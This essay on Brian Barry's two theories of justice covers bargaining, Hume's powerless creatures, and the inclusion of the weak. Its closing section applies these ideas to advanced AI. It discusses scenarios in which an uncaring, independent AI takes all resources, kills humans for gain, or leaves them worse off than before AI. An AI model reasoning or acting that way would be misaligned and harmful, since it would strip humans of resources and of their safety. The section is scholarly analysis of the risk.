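# Brian Barry's two theories of justice and the claims of powerless humans and AI systems

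## Barry's two theories of justice

The British political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished two rival ideas of what makes the rules of a society just, which he called justice as mutual advantage and justice as impartiality. According to the first, just rules are the terms of a bargain that leaves every party better off than it would be with no agreement. According to the second, they are rules that nobody could reasonably reject. The two ideas differ on what is owed to anyone who has little or nothing to bargain with. The distinction therefore matters for people whose labour advanced AI may make unnecessary, and for AI systems, if they can have claims of justice at all.

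Barry (1936–2009) studied at Oxford and held posts at a dozen institutions, including the London School of Economics and Columbia University. In *Brian Michael Barry*, a memoir for the British Academy, Weale (2010) ranked him as the leading European normative political theorist of his generation. Barry planned a *Treatise on Social Justice* in several volumes and finished two. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), he sorted existing theories into the two kinds, mutual advantage and impartiality, and found the first inadequate. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), he developed his own version of the second.

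Barry thought that David Hume and John Rawls, the two authors he discussed at most length, each held both theories at once. Hume argued from mutual advantage when he defended the rule that secure possession gives title to property, since he held that everyone gains from general respect for the rule. Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) revived the subject, also began with mutual advantage. He argued in 1958 that people would agree on fair principles because they benefit from cooperation in the circumstances of justice, which are moderate scarcity, moderate selfishness and a rough equality of power. He later had people choose the principles behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows who they will turn out to be. But the economist John Harsanyi had shown that people who merely calculated their own advantage there would pick whatever rules gave the best average result, and Rawls wanted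 rules that make the worst-off as well off as possible. According to the account of Barry's argument in the London Review of Books, Rawls had to assume some justice at the start to reach those rules.

### Justice as a bargain

Thomas Hobbes supplied the model for justice as mutual advantage in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people live in fear of violent death where no common power keeps order, so each has a purely selfish reason to accept restraints as long as the others do. His best-known modern heir is the philosopher David Gauthier, who tried in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to derive moral rules from a bargain among rational people who each want to do as well as possible for themselves.

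Any such bargain has a disagreement point, which is what each party would get if they reached no agreement. For Hobbes it is the war of all against all. In a wage negotiation it might be the worker's next-best job and the employer's next-best applicant. No party will accept less than its fallback, so the fallbacks shape the terms.

In a simple example, two parties can share 10 units if they agree, and they split equally the gain over their fallbacks, which are what each would get without agreement. If both fallbacks are 2, the gain is 6, so each party adds 3 and ends up with 5. If the fallbacks are 6 and 0, the gain is 4, so each adds 2 and they end up with 8 and 2. In general, a party with fallback *d* ends up with 5 + (*d* − *e*)/2, where *e* is the other party's fallback. Because only the difference between the fallbacks matters, a party can improve its terms as much by lowering the other's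 fallback as by raising its own. The split doesn't depend on who worked harder or who needs the units more.

A believer in mutual advantage cannot ignore the fallbacks and recommend 5 and 5 in both cases if self-interest is to be the motive. The party with a fallback of 6 would lose a unit by agreeing to 5 and would do better to walk away. *Justice as a Kind of Impartiality* (Nielsen 1994) quotes Barry making the general point: if an agreement did not match the parties' power, those with more power than their share reflected "would have an incentive to seek to upset it". Unequal terms therefore follow from the theory's reliance on self-interest.

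Gauthier's bargaining rule makes the largest concession by any party as small as possible, measured as a share of the most that party could have gained. In the example this again yields 8 and 2, since each side gives up half of its possible gain. But Gauthier also tried to correct the starting point by adding a proviso, adapted from John Locke, that nobody may bring to the bargain an advantage gained by making others worse off. He would reset the fallbacks before bargaining began if one party had 6 because it robbed the other, but would keep the 8 and 2 split if that party had 6 through talent or good fortune and had harmed no one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* reports that in 2013 Gauthier replaced the idea of a bargain with that of cooperators who leave no joint gain unused. His new measure of a fair share still starts from what each party would have without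 the benefits of cooperation.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

Barry opened *Theories of Justice* with a case that clearly shows the role of the fallback. It comes from *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Braithwaite 1955), the printed version of a lecture that the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite gave in Cambridge in December 1954. Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live in adjoining flats and can hear each other play. Both want to play in the evening. Braithwaite used the new mathematics of game theory to work out how they should divide the evenings fairly.

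He needed to know how strongly each man prefers each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives the preferences on scales that run, for each man separately, from 0 for his worst outcome to 1 for his best:

| What happens in the evening | Luke (piano) | Matthew (trumpet) |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
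| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

If they fail to agree, both play, which is the disagreement point. This is the worst outcome for Luke. Matthew does not enjoy the din either, but he prefers it to silence, so he can threaten to keep playing with little harm to himself. Luke cannot comfortably make the same threat.

To compare the two men's gains, Braithwaite needed a common unit. Suppes (1958) explains in his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* that Braithwaite got one from an assumption about strategies. Each man has a cautious strategy, which guarantees him the most he can be sure of, and another that holds down what his neighbour can get. Braithwaite assumed that each man would gain the same amount by switching from the cautious strategy to the other while his neighbour stayed cautious. With the numbers in the table, this makes one unit on Matthew's scale worth 1.2 units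 on Luke's. For the men to gain equally compared with the outcome where both play, Luke must have 17 out of every 43 evenings to himself and Matthew 26. Luke's average then rises from 0 to about 0.70. Matthew's rises from 0.11 to about 0.69, a gain of 0.58, or 0.70 on Luke's scale.

Other formulas give different figures, but the same person comes out ahead. John Nash's solution, which game theorists use most, picks the division that maximizes the product of the two gains. It would leave Luke one evening in fourteen, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*.

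Matthew gets the extra evenings because the noise bothers him less, not because he loves music more or plays better. If their preferences had been reversed, Luke would have had the advantage. Braithwaite meant his answer as an account of fair play, and it has some merit, since both men do better than they would if they both played at once. Suppes admired the lecture but doubted that its geometry would do much to persuade real neighbours. He was also sceptical of any "natural" unit for comparing preferences that did not follow from simple principles, and Braithwaite had defended his unit almost entirely with geometrical arguments. Rawls critically described the principle behind such solutions as "to each according to his threat advantage", and Barry likewise held that a theory of justice should not let unequal starting positions carry over directly into the terms of an agreement.

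### Whether self-interest can keep the bargain

Barry's further complaint concerns what happens after the parties have agreed. Cross (2001) reports in *A Theory of Impartial Justice* that Barry asked three questions of any theory of justice: what motive people have for behaving justly, what the criterion is for a just set of rules, and how the motive and the criterion connect. Barry considered a theory internally inconsistent if the motive would not lead people to keep rules that meet the criterion.

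Barry concluded that justice as mutual advantage is fundamentally unstable, because the motive for making the agreement also gives people reason to break it. The theory's motive, the wish to gain, seems to fit its criterion, which is that everyone gains. But each party gains most when the others keep the rules and it secretly does not. A self-interested person therefore has good reason to sign the agreement and, once the others are complying, good reason to look for ways to cheat undetected.

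Gauthier replied that this misreads how self-interest works over a lifetime. He argued that people do best when others trust them enough to include them in profitable arrangements, and that by far the surest way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. He had already put this in terms of dispositions in *Morals by Agreement*. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* describes his "constrained maximizer", a person disposed to cooperate with other cooperators even when cheating would benefit them more. Gauthier argued that such a person ends up better off than one who decides each time whether to keep a promise. The argument is persuasive for people who deal with each other repeatedly and can judge each other's characters fairly well. It is less persuasive when cheats are hard to spot or when one side does not need the other's trust.

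The philosopher Jonathan Wolff raised two objections to Barry. First, cheating threatens a society only if it becomes widespread and leads to more cheating, and whether that happens is a contingent fact that nobody can settle by inspecting the theory. Second, Wolff questioned the test itself, asking why a theory of justice must have anything to do with motives. A theory might correctly state what justice requires and leave it to parents, schools and courts to get people to do it.

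Cross defends Barry on most points, but he calls it an open question whether Gauthier or Barry is right about how many people would cheat, and finds it odd to make the nature of justice depend on the answer. He defends the three questions on the ground that we expect justice to move people beyond their own interest, which it can do only if the criterion comes with a motive that fits it. This seems the best reading of Barry, who himself dismissed the idea that a theory of justice must force people to behave justly whatever their inclinations as "an absurd demand". But it changes the charge from the claim that a society of bargainers would collapse to the claim that rules which only organise self-interest hardly deserve the name of justice, even if they last for centuries. The charge of instability is also awkward for Barry to press, because his own theory is exposed to it. Horton (1996), in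 *The Good, the Bad, and the Impartial*, observes that people will break any principles of justice when they stand to gain enough, unless keeping them is always in everyone's interest.

Barry considered a third view, justice as reciprocity, which tries to repair the motive. On this view, people keep the bargain because they want to act fairly, and having taken the benefits, they do their part. Barry rejected it because the criterion is unchanged. The parties' bargaining power still sets the rules, which may be plainly unfair. A person who cares about fairness has no steady reason to uphold an arrangement such as 8 and 2 if the only thing in its favour is that one side could do without a deal. Wolff (1996), in *Rational, Fair, and Reasonable*, thought it a mistake to look for a single correct theory and argued for keeping mutual advantage, reciprocity and impartiality together.

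### Rules that nobody could reasonably reject

Justice as impartiality starts from a different motive, which Barry took from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In 1982 Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Barry took this test, which Scanlon intended as an account of morality in general, and used it for the narrower job of finding just rules for a society.

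This theory again imagines an agreement. The parties still have aims of their own, but they also want, in a phrase of Barry's that Cross quotes, "principles that others similarly motivated could also accept". This is the agreement motive, the desire to live by rules that one can justify to the people who have to live under them. Someone with this motive cannot support a rule by pointing to the strength of their own position, because strength gives the other party a reason to submit but no reason to think the rule is right. Barry therefore defines justice on this approach, in a definition Nielsen cites, as what rational people would agree on under "conditions that do not allow for bargaining power to be translated into advantage". The agreement must also be "unforced". The critic de Jasay (1996), in *Justice as Something Else*, points out that Scanlon counts an agreement as forced when someone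 is in a weak bargaining position and others use this to insist on better terms, even if nobody has threatened anyone.

Rawls kept bargaining power out of the agreement by placing the parties behind a veil of ignorance, where they do not know their talents, wealth or place in society and so cannot exploit them. Barry objected that if nobody knows who they are, there are no distinct parties left to agree, only one calculation that any of them could carry out alone. Suppose that a rule benefits ninety-five people in a hundred at the expense of the other five. Someone behind the veil might accept it as a good bet, but someone who knows that they are one of the five can object. Barry wanted a procedure in which that objection counts, because telling people who do badly under a policy that others do very well does not justify it to them. So in his version people know exactly who they are and what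 they have, and the agreement motive, rather than ignorance, keeps them from exploiting their advantages.

In the split of 8 and 2, the party with 2 can ask why it should accept a rule that gives the other four times as much. The richer party can reply that without an agreement it would have 6 and the poorer party would have nothing. This explains why the poorer party might sign, but it doesn't show that rejecting the rule would be unreasonable, so the argument fails Scanlon's test. Believers in mutual advantage also think no agreement can leave the richer party with less than its fallback of 6. Barry thinks the 6 needs a justification like any other holding. If it has none, the richer party may have to accept 5, which is less than it would have had without dealing with the other at all.

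It is less clear whether Barry would insist on 5 and 5. De Jasay, relying partly on a 1994 essay, takes him to mean that whoever gets less than anyone else may always reject the rules, so only equality survives. He also reports Barry's view that just institutions should counteract the effects of good and bad fortune, which leaves some room for inequalities that result from people's free choices. Weale's reading, based on the examples in *Justice as Impartiality*, is milder. The parties would veto rules that leave them in absolute deprivation, or in relative deprivation above a certain threshold. They would also veto any rule that stopped governments from taxing people to pay for public goods. On this reading, the poorer party has a decisive objection if 2 units are too few to live on, but if 2 units provide a comfortable life, that party has to show that the gap itself is too wide.

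### Redundant or indeterminate?

Barry's critics seized on this kind of uncertainty. Several of them, including Weale, who later wrote a memoir of Barry, contributed to *Impartiality, Neutrality and Justice*, a 1998 collection on *Justice as Impartiality*. Weale called the imagined agreement an "unnecessary theoretical epicycle". He thought a contract argument was worth making if it contained some element of surprise, but Barry's starts from the premise that people are moral equals and arrives, predictably, at rules that treat them as equals.

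Barry largely accepted the description and denied that it did any harm. As Cross explains his position, the agreement is an aid to orderly thinking, and anything it helps us work out we could have worked out without it. In *Contractual Justice: A Modest Defence*, a reply to earlier critics, Barry (1996) considers whether the device is necessary and, if not, whether it is still useful. He also endorses an "equivalence" view of the relation between justice and reasonable rejection. This appears to mean that the just rules are the same as the rules no one could reasonably reject, but that being unrejectable is not what makes them just. That answers Weale, but if the imagined agreement adds nothing of its own, the theory's conclusions depend entirely on the judgements about what is reasonable that go into it.

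Richard Arneson criticized this same point, arguing that Scanlon's test only tells people to follow the moral rules backed by the best moral reasons, which is compatible with any rules and so selects none. De Jasay, who was much less sympathetic to Barry's politics, made the same complaint. He argued that "reasonable" would have to work like "25 degrees centigrade" but in fact works like "warm".

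Barry's direct reply was that the parties to the agreement share a standard of reasonableness because the theory gives them one. Even Cross finds this slightly unhelpful, since it leaves the standard undefined, and he looks for a better answer in the rest of the theory. The parties accept that no view of the good life is certain enough to impose on people who do not share it, so nobody can reject a rule merely because it fails to favour their religion or their ideals. The parties then argue only about how to treat people as equals, which leaves much less room for disagreement. Horton quotes Barry as "not in the least embarrassed" to have brought substantive moral ideas into his account of what people could reasonably reject, but complains that Barry never gives criteria for telling which considerations count.

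In *Theories of Justice*, Barry proposed two methods. The first is to ask whether anyone could reasonably accept a practice. This is enough to condemn slavery and apartheid but, as Weale notes, it settles little beyond such cases. The second is to see what rules emerge in real societies where conditions come closest to impartiality, meaning that every section of society has a political voice, people debate public questions openly, and citizens have some sense of one another's needs. This makes the theory less empty than Arneson suggests, but many answers must wait for evidence and for agreement about which societies qualify. In the case of the 10 units, Barry's test rules out the only argument that mutual advantage offers for an 8-2 split, but it cannot choose between, say, 5-5 and 6-4 without more information about the parties and how they came by their fallbacks.

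## Who is left out when justice depends on bargaining power

In the 8-2 split the weaker party still gets a little, because the stronger party gains by dealing with it. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume considered a case in which the stronger side has nothing to gain. He imagined a species living among humans, rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us "feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would not "lie under any restraint of justice with regard to them". He argued that they could have no property, since they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them.

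### The circumstances of justice

Hume's conclusion follows from his view of what justice is for. As Sugden (2019) explains in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, Hume used the word for the rules that secure stable possession, the transfer of property by consent and the keeping of promises. He thought everyone gains from these rules, but only under certain conditions, known as the circumstances of justice. The first is moderate scarcity, because people don't need property when everything is plentiful and can't respect it when there is too little to keep them alive. The second is moderate selfishness, because perfectly generous people would not need the rules and utterly wicked people would not keep them. The third, which the example of the weak species illustrates, is a rough equality of power, because a side that can take what it likes without any loss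 to itself gains nothing from rules that restrain it.

Zagorac (2015) argues in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* that Hume's creatures would get too little from humanity alone. Hume believed that we can sympathise with any creature that feels, but also that we are "naturally very limited in our kindness and affection" and act mostly for those close to us. He recognised some firm duties, such as a father's duty to care for his children and a rich man's duty to share with the needy. Beyond these, he thought it admirable to help the weak, but not vicious to fail to help distant strangers. Sugden reads Hume more generously, pointing out that obligations of humanity and of justice come from different feelings for Hume but have the same force, and that the law in Hume's time required every British parish to support its destitute. The law can make kindness a firmer obligation,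 but Hume's creatures would have no way to press for such a law, or to complain if their masters repealed it.

Hume knew that people could misuse the idea. He wrote that Europeans in the Americas had been tempted to imagine themselves as far above the native peoples as humans are above his imaginary species, and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Sugden notes that Hume never explained what made their conduct unjust as well as inhumane.

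Barry made the point in "Circumstances of Justice and Future Generations" (1978), which Brandstedt (2015) discusses in *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice*. The Sioux chief Red Cloud had asked the whites for justice. Barry wrote that a follower of Hume would have to say Red Cloud was mistaken to think justice applied, "given the superiority of the rifle to the bow and arrow". On the same view, apartheid South Africa and Nazi Germany would have been outside the scope of justice rather than unjust. A defender of Hume could answer that the Sioux were far from powerless, since Red Cloud had forced the US Army to abandon its forts on the Bozeman Trail in 1868. But that answer implies that the Sioux had a good claim to justice in 1868 and a worse one each time the army grew stronger, which is hard to believe.

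Barry rejected most of the other conditions too. He accepted that justice does not apply where there is plenty of everything, but he denied that extreme scarcity suspends it, because a doctor who cannot treat every patient can still choose among them unfairly. He also thought that perfectly benevolent people could still live under unjust arrangements. In *Theories of Justice* he defended the principle behind these criticisms, that a person can have a claim of justice against someone without being able to help or harm them.

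Hope (2010) disputes that Hume is Barry's proper target, arguing in *The Circumstances of Justice* that Hume did not build mutual advantage into the conditions. Brandstedt also wants to keep the conditions, as a description of the practical problem that justice solves, and cites Onora O'Neill's remark that they are in the first place the circumstances of injustice. This seems a sensible way to read the list, but it doesn't support Hume's verdict on the weak species. If the conditions only describe when people need rules, the weak seem to need rules most when power is very unequal. Excluding the weak requires a further claim about what makes rules just.

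### The exclusion argument

Justice as mutual advantage supplies that claim, and the argument then runs as follows:

1. Just rules are those that self-interested parties would agree to.
2. Self-interested parties make agreements only with those who can benefit or harm them.
3. Some beings can do neither.
4. So nobody owes those beings anything as a matter of justice.

The second premise is too simple. A horse or a slave can be very useful to an owner, but an owner who can get the work by force has no reason to bargain for it. Peter Vallentyne, whom Van Schoelandt (2022) quotes in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, therefore describes the excluded as those who offer others no benefit beyond what the others "can obtain unilaterally". In *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, Eriksson (2022) adds that few people can contribute nothing at all, but a self-interested partner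 cares whether someone adds more than they take out.

The 10-unit example shows both points. Suppose the weaker party has a fallback of 0 and the two parties split the gain from an agreement equally. The weaker party gets 2 units when the stronger party's fallback is 6, 1 when it is 8, and 0 when it is 10, because an agreement then produces no gain to divide. The same rule applies in all three cases. Now suppose the stronger party's fallback is still 10, and the weaker party can raise the total to 11 but needs 2 units to survive. An equal split of the gain gives the weaker party half a unit. If the stronger party handed over 2 units, it would have 9 left, which is less than it would have alone.

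Future generations fit the argument best. Rawls wrote that "we can do something for posterity but it can do nothing for us", and concluded that in this respect the question of justice does not arise. Power among contemporaries can shift, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* observes, whereas people in the distant future will never have any power over us. Some philosophers reply that each generation can repay the one before it by providing for the one after. Neighbouring generations also overlap, so the young can one day support or neglect the old. This overlap gives self-interested people some reason to treat their own children well, but no reason to worry about buried waste that will start to leak in five hundred years.

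A theory of mutual advantage can cover some helpless people. Van Schoelandt points out that it easily covers people who are asleep, because they will wake up and everyone sleeps. Much the same is true of most children and of people who are briefly ill. The difficult cases are people born with severe disabilities, who may never produce as much as they need, and animals, whose labour, milk and meat humans can take without their agreement.

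Gauthier accepted these exclusions, writing in *Morals by Agreement* that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He told readers who found this intuitively wrong to trust the theory, and asked what weight an intuition could have if morality is to be part of rational choice. His position is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already agree that morality has to come from rational self-interest. Others will take the exclusions as evidence against that view.

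### Can mutual advantage protect the weak?

Gauthier's proviso cancels any advantage that the stronger party gained by making the weaker party worse off, but it changes nothing if the stronger party would have had the same advantage anyway. It also gives no one a right to be helped, because a person who could not survive alone is no worse off with neighbours who let her starve than with no neighbours at all.

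Whom the proviso protects also depends on why anyone would accept it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, the starting point must be free of coercion if the parties are to keep the agreement afterwards. That gives a self-interested person a reason to respect the proviso towards people they mean to cooperate with, but not towards Hume's creatures, whose compliance nobody needs. Gauthier could extend the proviso to those with nothing to offer, but this would make it harder to answer a complaint from Peter Vanderschraaf, who himself defends mutual advantage. In a passage Eriksson quotes, Vanderschraaf objects that the proviso already brings in natural rights of Locke's kind, so the theory is no longer purely one of mutual advantage.

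In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) offers another reply. He argues that critics wrongly attribute to the theory a "Contribution Requirement", the rule that only those who add to the joint gains may share in them. Mutual advantage requires that the contributors all do better than they would without rules, but it allows rules that benefit other people as well.

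Vanderschraaf supports this with a game, which Eriksson describes as it appears in Vanderschraaf's later book *Strategic Justice* (2019). Members of a community meet in random pairs, round after round, with no fixed end. One of each pair produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other. An active partner can refuse the offer, which leaves both with nothing, but an inactive partner can do nothing. The community's rule is to offer half to innocent partners and nothing to guilty ones, meaning those who have ever offered an innocent partner less than half. Active partners also refuse any offer from a guilty provider, however generous. So a provider who keeps everything from a helpless partner gains once but loses in later rounds. Since all providers are inactive some of the time, they do better under this rule than if they shared only with active partners. Vanderschraaf calculates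 that even a provider who meets only inactive partners benefits from the rule if he is inactive more than about 29% of the time. The rule also protects members who are always inactive.

Sugden gives a simpler version, based on the collections that some British working-class communities held for sick workmates before the welfare state. In each round, a randomly chosen member falls sick, and the others contribute if that member is in good standing. Anyone who refuses to pay loses good standing until they next make a required payment, but members who can never pay keep it.

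Suppose such a fund has ten members, one of whom can never pay, and each contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient. An able member who falls sick receives 3 from each of the other eight able members, or 24 in total. A member who refuses to pay saves 1 but has a one-in-ten chance of falling sick in the next round with no support, an expected loss of about 2.4 if the fund is likely to continue. Able members therefore do better by contributing, even when the recipient is the member who can never pay.

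The same figures illustrate Eriksson's objection to the reply. An able member of this fund receives 2.4 per round on average and pays 0.9, a net gain of 1.5. If the fund excluded the member who cannot pay, the able members would still receive 2.4 but would pay only 0.8, so their gain would rise to 1.6. Both funds are stable and better than no fund. Eriksson asks why self-interested people would choose the fund that includes this member, given that it is usually easy to tell who will never be able to contribute. The threat of punishment does not explain this choice, because the right punishments can keep almost any rule in place. Sugden agrees that a relationship between those who can give aid and those who never can is not mutually advantageous. He thinks people would include those who can never give aid out of humanity, and self-interest would then keep the practice going. As a follower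 of Hume, he sees no need to call the result justice.

Vanderschraaf has still shown that a society built on mutual advantage need not exclude the permanently weak, though it may. Van Schoelandt concedes that the theory offers them no guarantee, but replies that a guarantee is too much to ask of a conception of justice. People who are weak only at times get much firmer protection, because everyone expects to need it. Vanderschraaf himself worries that without a Contribution Requirement the theory could become too inclusive and extend to embryos and some animals. Both this worry and the lack of a guarantee arise because the theory permits a society either to include or to exclude a group, without providing a basis for choosing.

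Other philosophers keep the requirement and argue that more people meet it than one might think. Many disabled people could contribute if society paid for ramps or rehabilitation, but self-interested taxpayers would pay only if they expected to get back more than they spent. Lawrence Becker proposes a social insurance scheme that would provide decent care for anyone who needs it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry notes that people who know they are healthy have no selfish reason to pay the same premiums as people who are already disabled.

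The weak may also be protected by someone powerful who cares about them. In an example from the same entry, Bob agrees to deal with Jane only if she accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko, who thereby gains moral standing. Rawls similarly suggested that the parties to his agreement care about their descendants. Barry objected that on this approach "the limits of caring are the limits of justice". Eriksson has the same worry about disabled people, whose parents may love them but will usually die first. She adds that a person whose survival depends on making someone else feel loved is in a poor position to object to abuse. This kind of protection covers only those whom somebody strong happens to love, and only while that person is able to insist on it, so dogs would benefit more than pigs.

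### Whom impartiality includes

Barry's theory begins with the premise that human beings are fundamentally equal, so anyone who has to live under a rule may object to it, whatever their power and even if they have nothing to offer. The weaker party's objection to the 8-2 split is equally valid against a 10-0 split.

According to Cross, the philosopher Matt Matravers objected that justice as impartiality can stand up to mutual advantage only with a "thick" commitment to human equality. He suggested that Barry might be happy to say that his book was about what follows if one accepts that commitment, and Barry acknowledged that this was his position. Cross sees no great harm in that, since every theory has premises. But it leaves Barry with nothing to say to a powerful person who denies that the weak are his equals, whereas Gauthier tried to give a reason for justice to someone who cares only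 about himself. The premise lets the weak call it unjust when the strong lack the agreement motive, but it gives them no means of enforcing what others owe them. They still depend on the strong having that motive, much as Hume's creatures depend on kindness.

The premise covers severely disabled people, and Barry applied it to future generations as well. In *Sustainability and intergenerational justice*, Barry (1997) argued that people should not suffer for circumstances they are not responsible for, so it is unjust to leave our successors a planet with fewer opportunities than we have. But he did not extend it beyond human beings, and wrote in a note to the 1999 version of the essay that his wide conception of justice rules out obligations to non-human animals and to nature. This leaves the status of Hume's creatures unclear, because they are rational but not human. Their status depends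 on whether Barry's equality belongs to members of our species or to any being with the capacities that make human beings equal.

Scanlon, whose test Barry borrowed, gave two different answers to the question of which beings are owed justification. In his 1982 essay, "Contractualism and Utilitarianism", he proposed that we can owe justification to a being if things can go better or worse for it, its good is similar enough to ours for us to compare the two, and it has a point of view, so that there is something it is like to be that being. The being need not be able to speak or agree, since a trustee can consider what it would be reasonable to reject on its behalf. A tomato plant doesn't qualify, even though someone could act as its trustee, because it has no point of view. Animals that feel pain seem to qualify.

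In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon drew the boundary more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that he now based his account on the value of beings who can assess reasons and justifications. Hume's creatures would still qualify, because they can reason and their weakness is irrelevant. Scanlon also included infants and people with severe mental disabilities. He argued that being born to human parents is itself a strong reason to give someone the same status as other humans. He suggested that our duties to animals may belong to a different part of morality, or that trustees may receive justifications on animals' behalf.

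The test needs no special provision for future people, because they will be able to reason. If a power plant will leak radiation in two centuries, the people it will harm have an obvious ground for objecting to it. The test is harder to apply when our choices determine who will exist. In an example of Derek Parfit's, Mary chooses to conceive a child who will be born in winter with serious ailments, because having a different, healthy child in summer would be slightly less convenient. The winter child's life is worth living and he would otherwise never have existed, so it is hard to say what he could complain of. Some contractualists answer that Mary shows too little respect for her future child, whoever that turns out to be. The difficulty would remain even if the child could retaliate, so it does not come from his lack of power.

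Critics question whether animals need a trustee to object on their behalf. Suppose a principle allows farmers to keep hens in small cages. A trustee would object that the hens suffer, and someone would have to weigh that objection against the farmers' objection to a ban. Utilitarians reply that the trustee is unnecessary, because the suffering makes the practice wrong whether or not anyone could complain of it for the hens. Contractualists can answer that their theory describes one kind of wrong, the kind we do to those to whom we can justify ourselves, and that cruelty to animals is another kind. That answer is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up on trustees for hens. Trustees are easier to defend for infants, who will usually grow up to judge whether the trustee spoke for them well.

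## Humans without bargaining power after advanced AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tests Gauthier's theory on two men, Big and Little. Each can produce one happy day for himself or two for the other, so if they cooperate each gets two. But Big can also produce three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. Little, unlike Hume's weak species, has something to offer, but if Big is an egoist, Gauthier's theory gives him no reason to spare Little, because three days are more than he would get by cooperating. The same would be true if Little could offer only 1.1 days and Big could get 1.2 by burning him. Gauthier's proviso does not protect Little, since it covers only people with whom Big means to cooperate. Carlsmith thinks that advanced AI systems might be in Big's position and humans in Little's, and he warns against expecting these systems to become cooperative just because they are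 intelligent.

A more hopeful view is that humans and AI will continue to need each other. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that if AI complements human work, people "remain indispensable for value creation and retain bargaining power". Mohseni (2026) examines this hope in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, using a model of bargaining between the human and AI populations. Mohseni does not discuss Barry or ask which outcomes are just, so it is an inference that the model also indicates what justice as mutual advantage would give humans.

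### How long exchange can protect humans

The model relies on two reference points. The no-interaction baseline is how well off a party would be if the other did not exist, which for humans means the world before AI. The disagreement point is how well off a party would be if the two failed to reach an agreement. For humans this can be much lower, because they might lose a conflict with AI systems, or the systems might outbid them for land, energy and materials. Since a bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement point, both sides can freely accept a peaceful agreement that leaves humans worse off than if AI had never existed.

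Humans receive a share *x* of the resources and the AI receives the rest. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, so their baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. AI raises *s*, so a smaller share, x_h = 1/*s*, now makes humans as well off as they were before. If *s* is 5, humans need a fifth of the resources to match their baseline.

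The AI's output towards its own goals is its capability, κ, times its share of the resources, as long as humans get at least x̄, the share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure running. If humans get less than x̄, the AI's output is θ times what its capability and share would otherwise produce. θ therefore measures the AI's independence from humans, ranging from 0, where it can produce nothing without them, to 1, where it can produce just as much without them.

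An AI that does not care about humans can take all the resources and produce κθ, or it can give humans a large enough share *x* and produce κ(1 − *x*). It gains from dealing with them only if *x* is below 1 − θ. Humans are better off than before AI only if *x* is above x_h. Both sides can therefore gain only while

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

If *s* is 5 and x̄ is 0.1, this requires θ to be below 0.8. At θ = 0.5, any share between 0.2 and 0.5 makes both sides better off. At θ = 0.85, the AI would give up at most 0.15, which is worth 0.53 to humans, less than their baseline of 0.632. Capability doesn't affect the condition because it multiplies what the AI can produce with humans and without them equally. But Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will also be more independent, as it learns to do all human work and robots take over chipmaking. If new tasks for humans kept appearing, this might never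 happen.

Humans may end up worse off than they were before AI even when both sides would gain from an agreement. Suppose again that θ = 0.5, and that without an agreement humans would get 0.316, half of the 0.632 they had before AI. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them only x̄ = 0.1, the share that keeps people working. They would accept because that share is worth 0.393 to them, which is more than they would get without an agreement but less than they had before AI. If the disagreement point is the right place to start, justice as mutual advantage gives no grounds for objecting to these terms. Gauthier would presumably object that the AI had made humans worse off before the bargaining began, but the AI has a reason to respect his proviso only while it wants human cooperation.

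The economics writer Noah Smith uses the principle of comparative advantage to offer a reason to think that human cooperation will always add something. Even if AI is better than people at every task, the supply of AI is limited, so it makes sense to use AI where its advantage is greatest and leave other work to people. Mohseni accepts that this would keep θ below 1, but points out that humans must add more than the share they need. If θ is 0.9, human cooperation adds a tenth of the AI's potential output, so the AI will give humans at most 0.1, half of what they need in the example. Competition between AIs could raise the humans' share only to that limit. People also compete with each other. If the AI can get the same input from several groups, they will undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement point. A union could prevent this for as long as the AI needed the input. Smith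 allows for an exception to his argument. If energy can be turned into computing, it could be profitable to starve people in order to make more AI.

Humans who add nothing might still have a threat to bargain with, as the trumpeter Matthew does. At θ = 1, an uncaring AI will leave humans above their baseline only if they could destroy more than a fraction x_h, here a fifth, of what it can produce. The ability to destroy 30 units is enough if the AI can produce 100, but not if it can produce 1,000, because 30 units is then only 3%. Even when the threat is large enough, the AI would be better off without humans, so this would be deterrence rather than mutual benefit.

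### When AI no longer needs humans

Once humans have neither kind of leverage, their position depends on alignment. Mohseni represents this by a number α between 0 and 1, the weight that the AI gives to the human payoff, with 1 − α as the weight on its own goals. An independent AI that gives humans x_h loses κx_h units of its own output and raises the human payoff by 0.632. It is willing to do this only if α is at least

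κx_h/(κx_h + 0.632).

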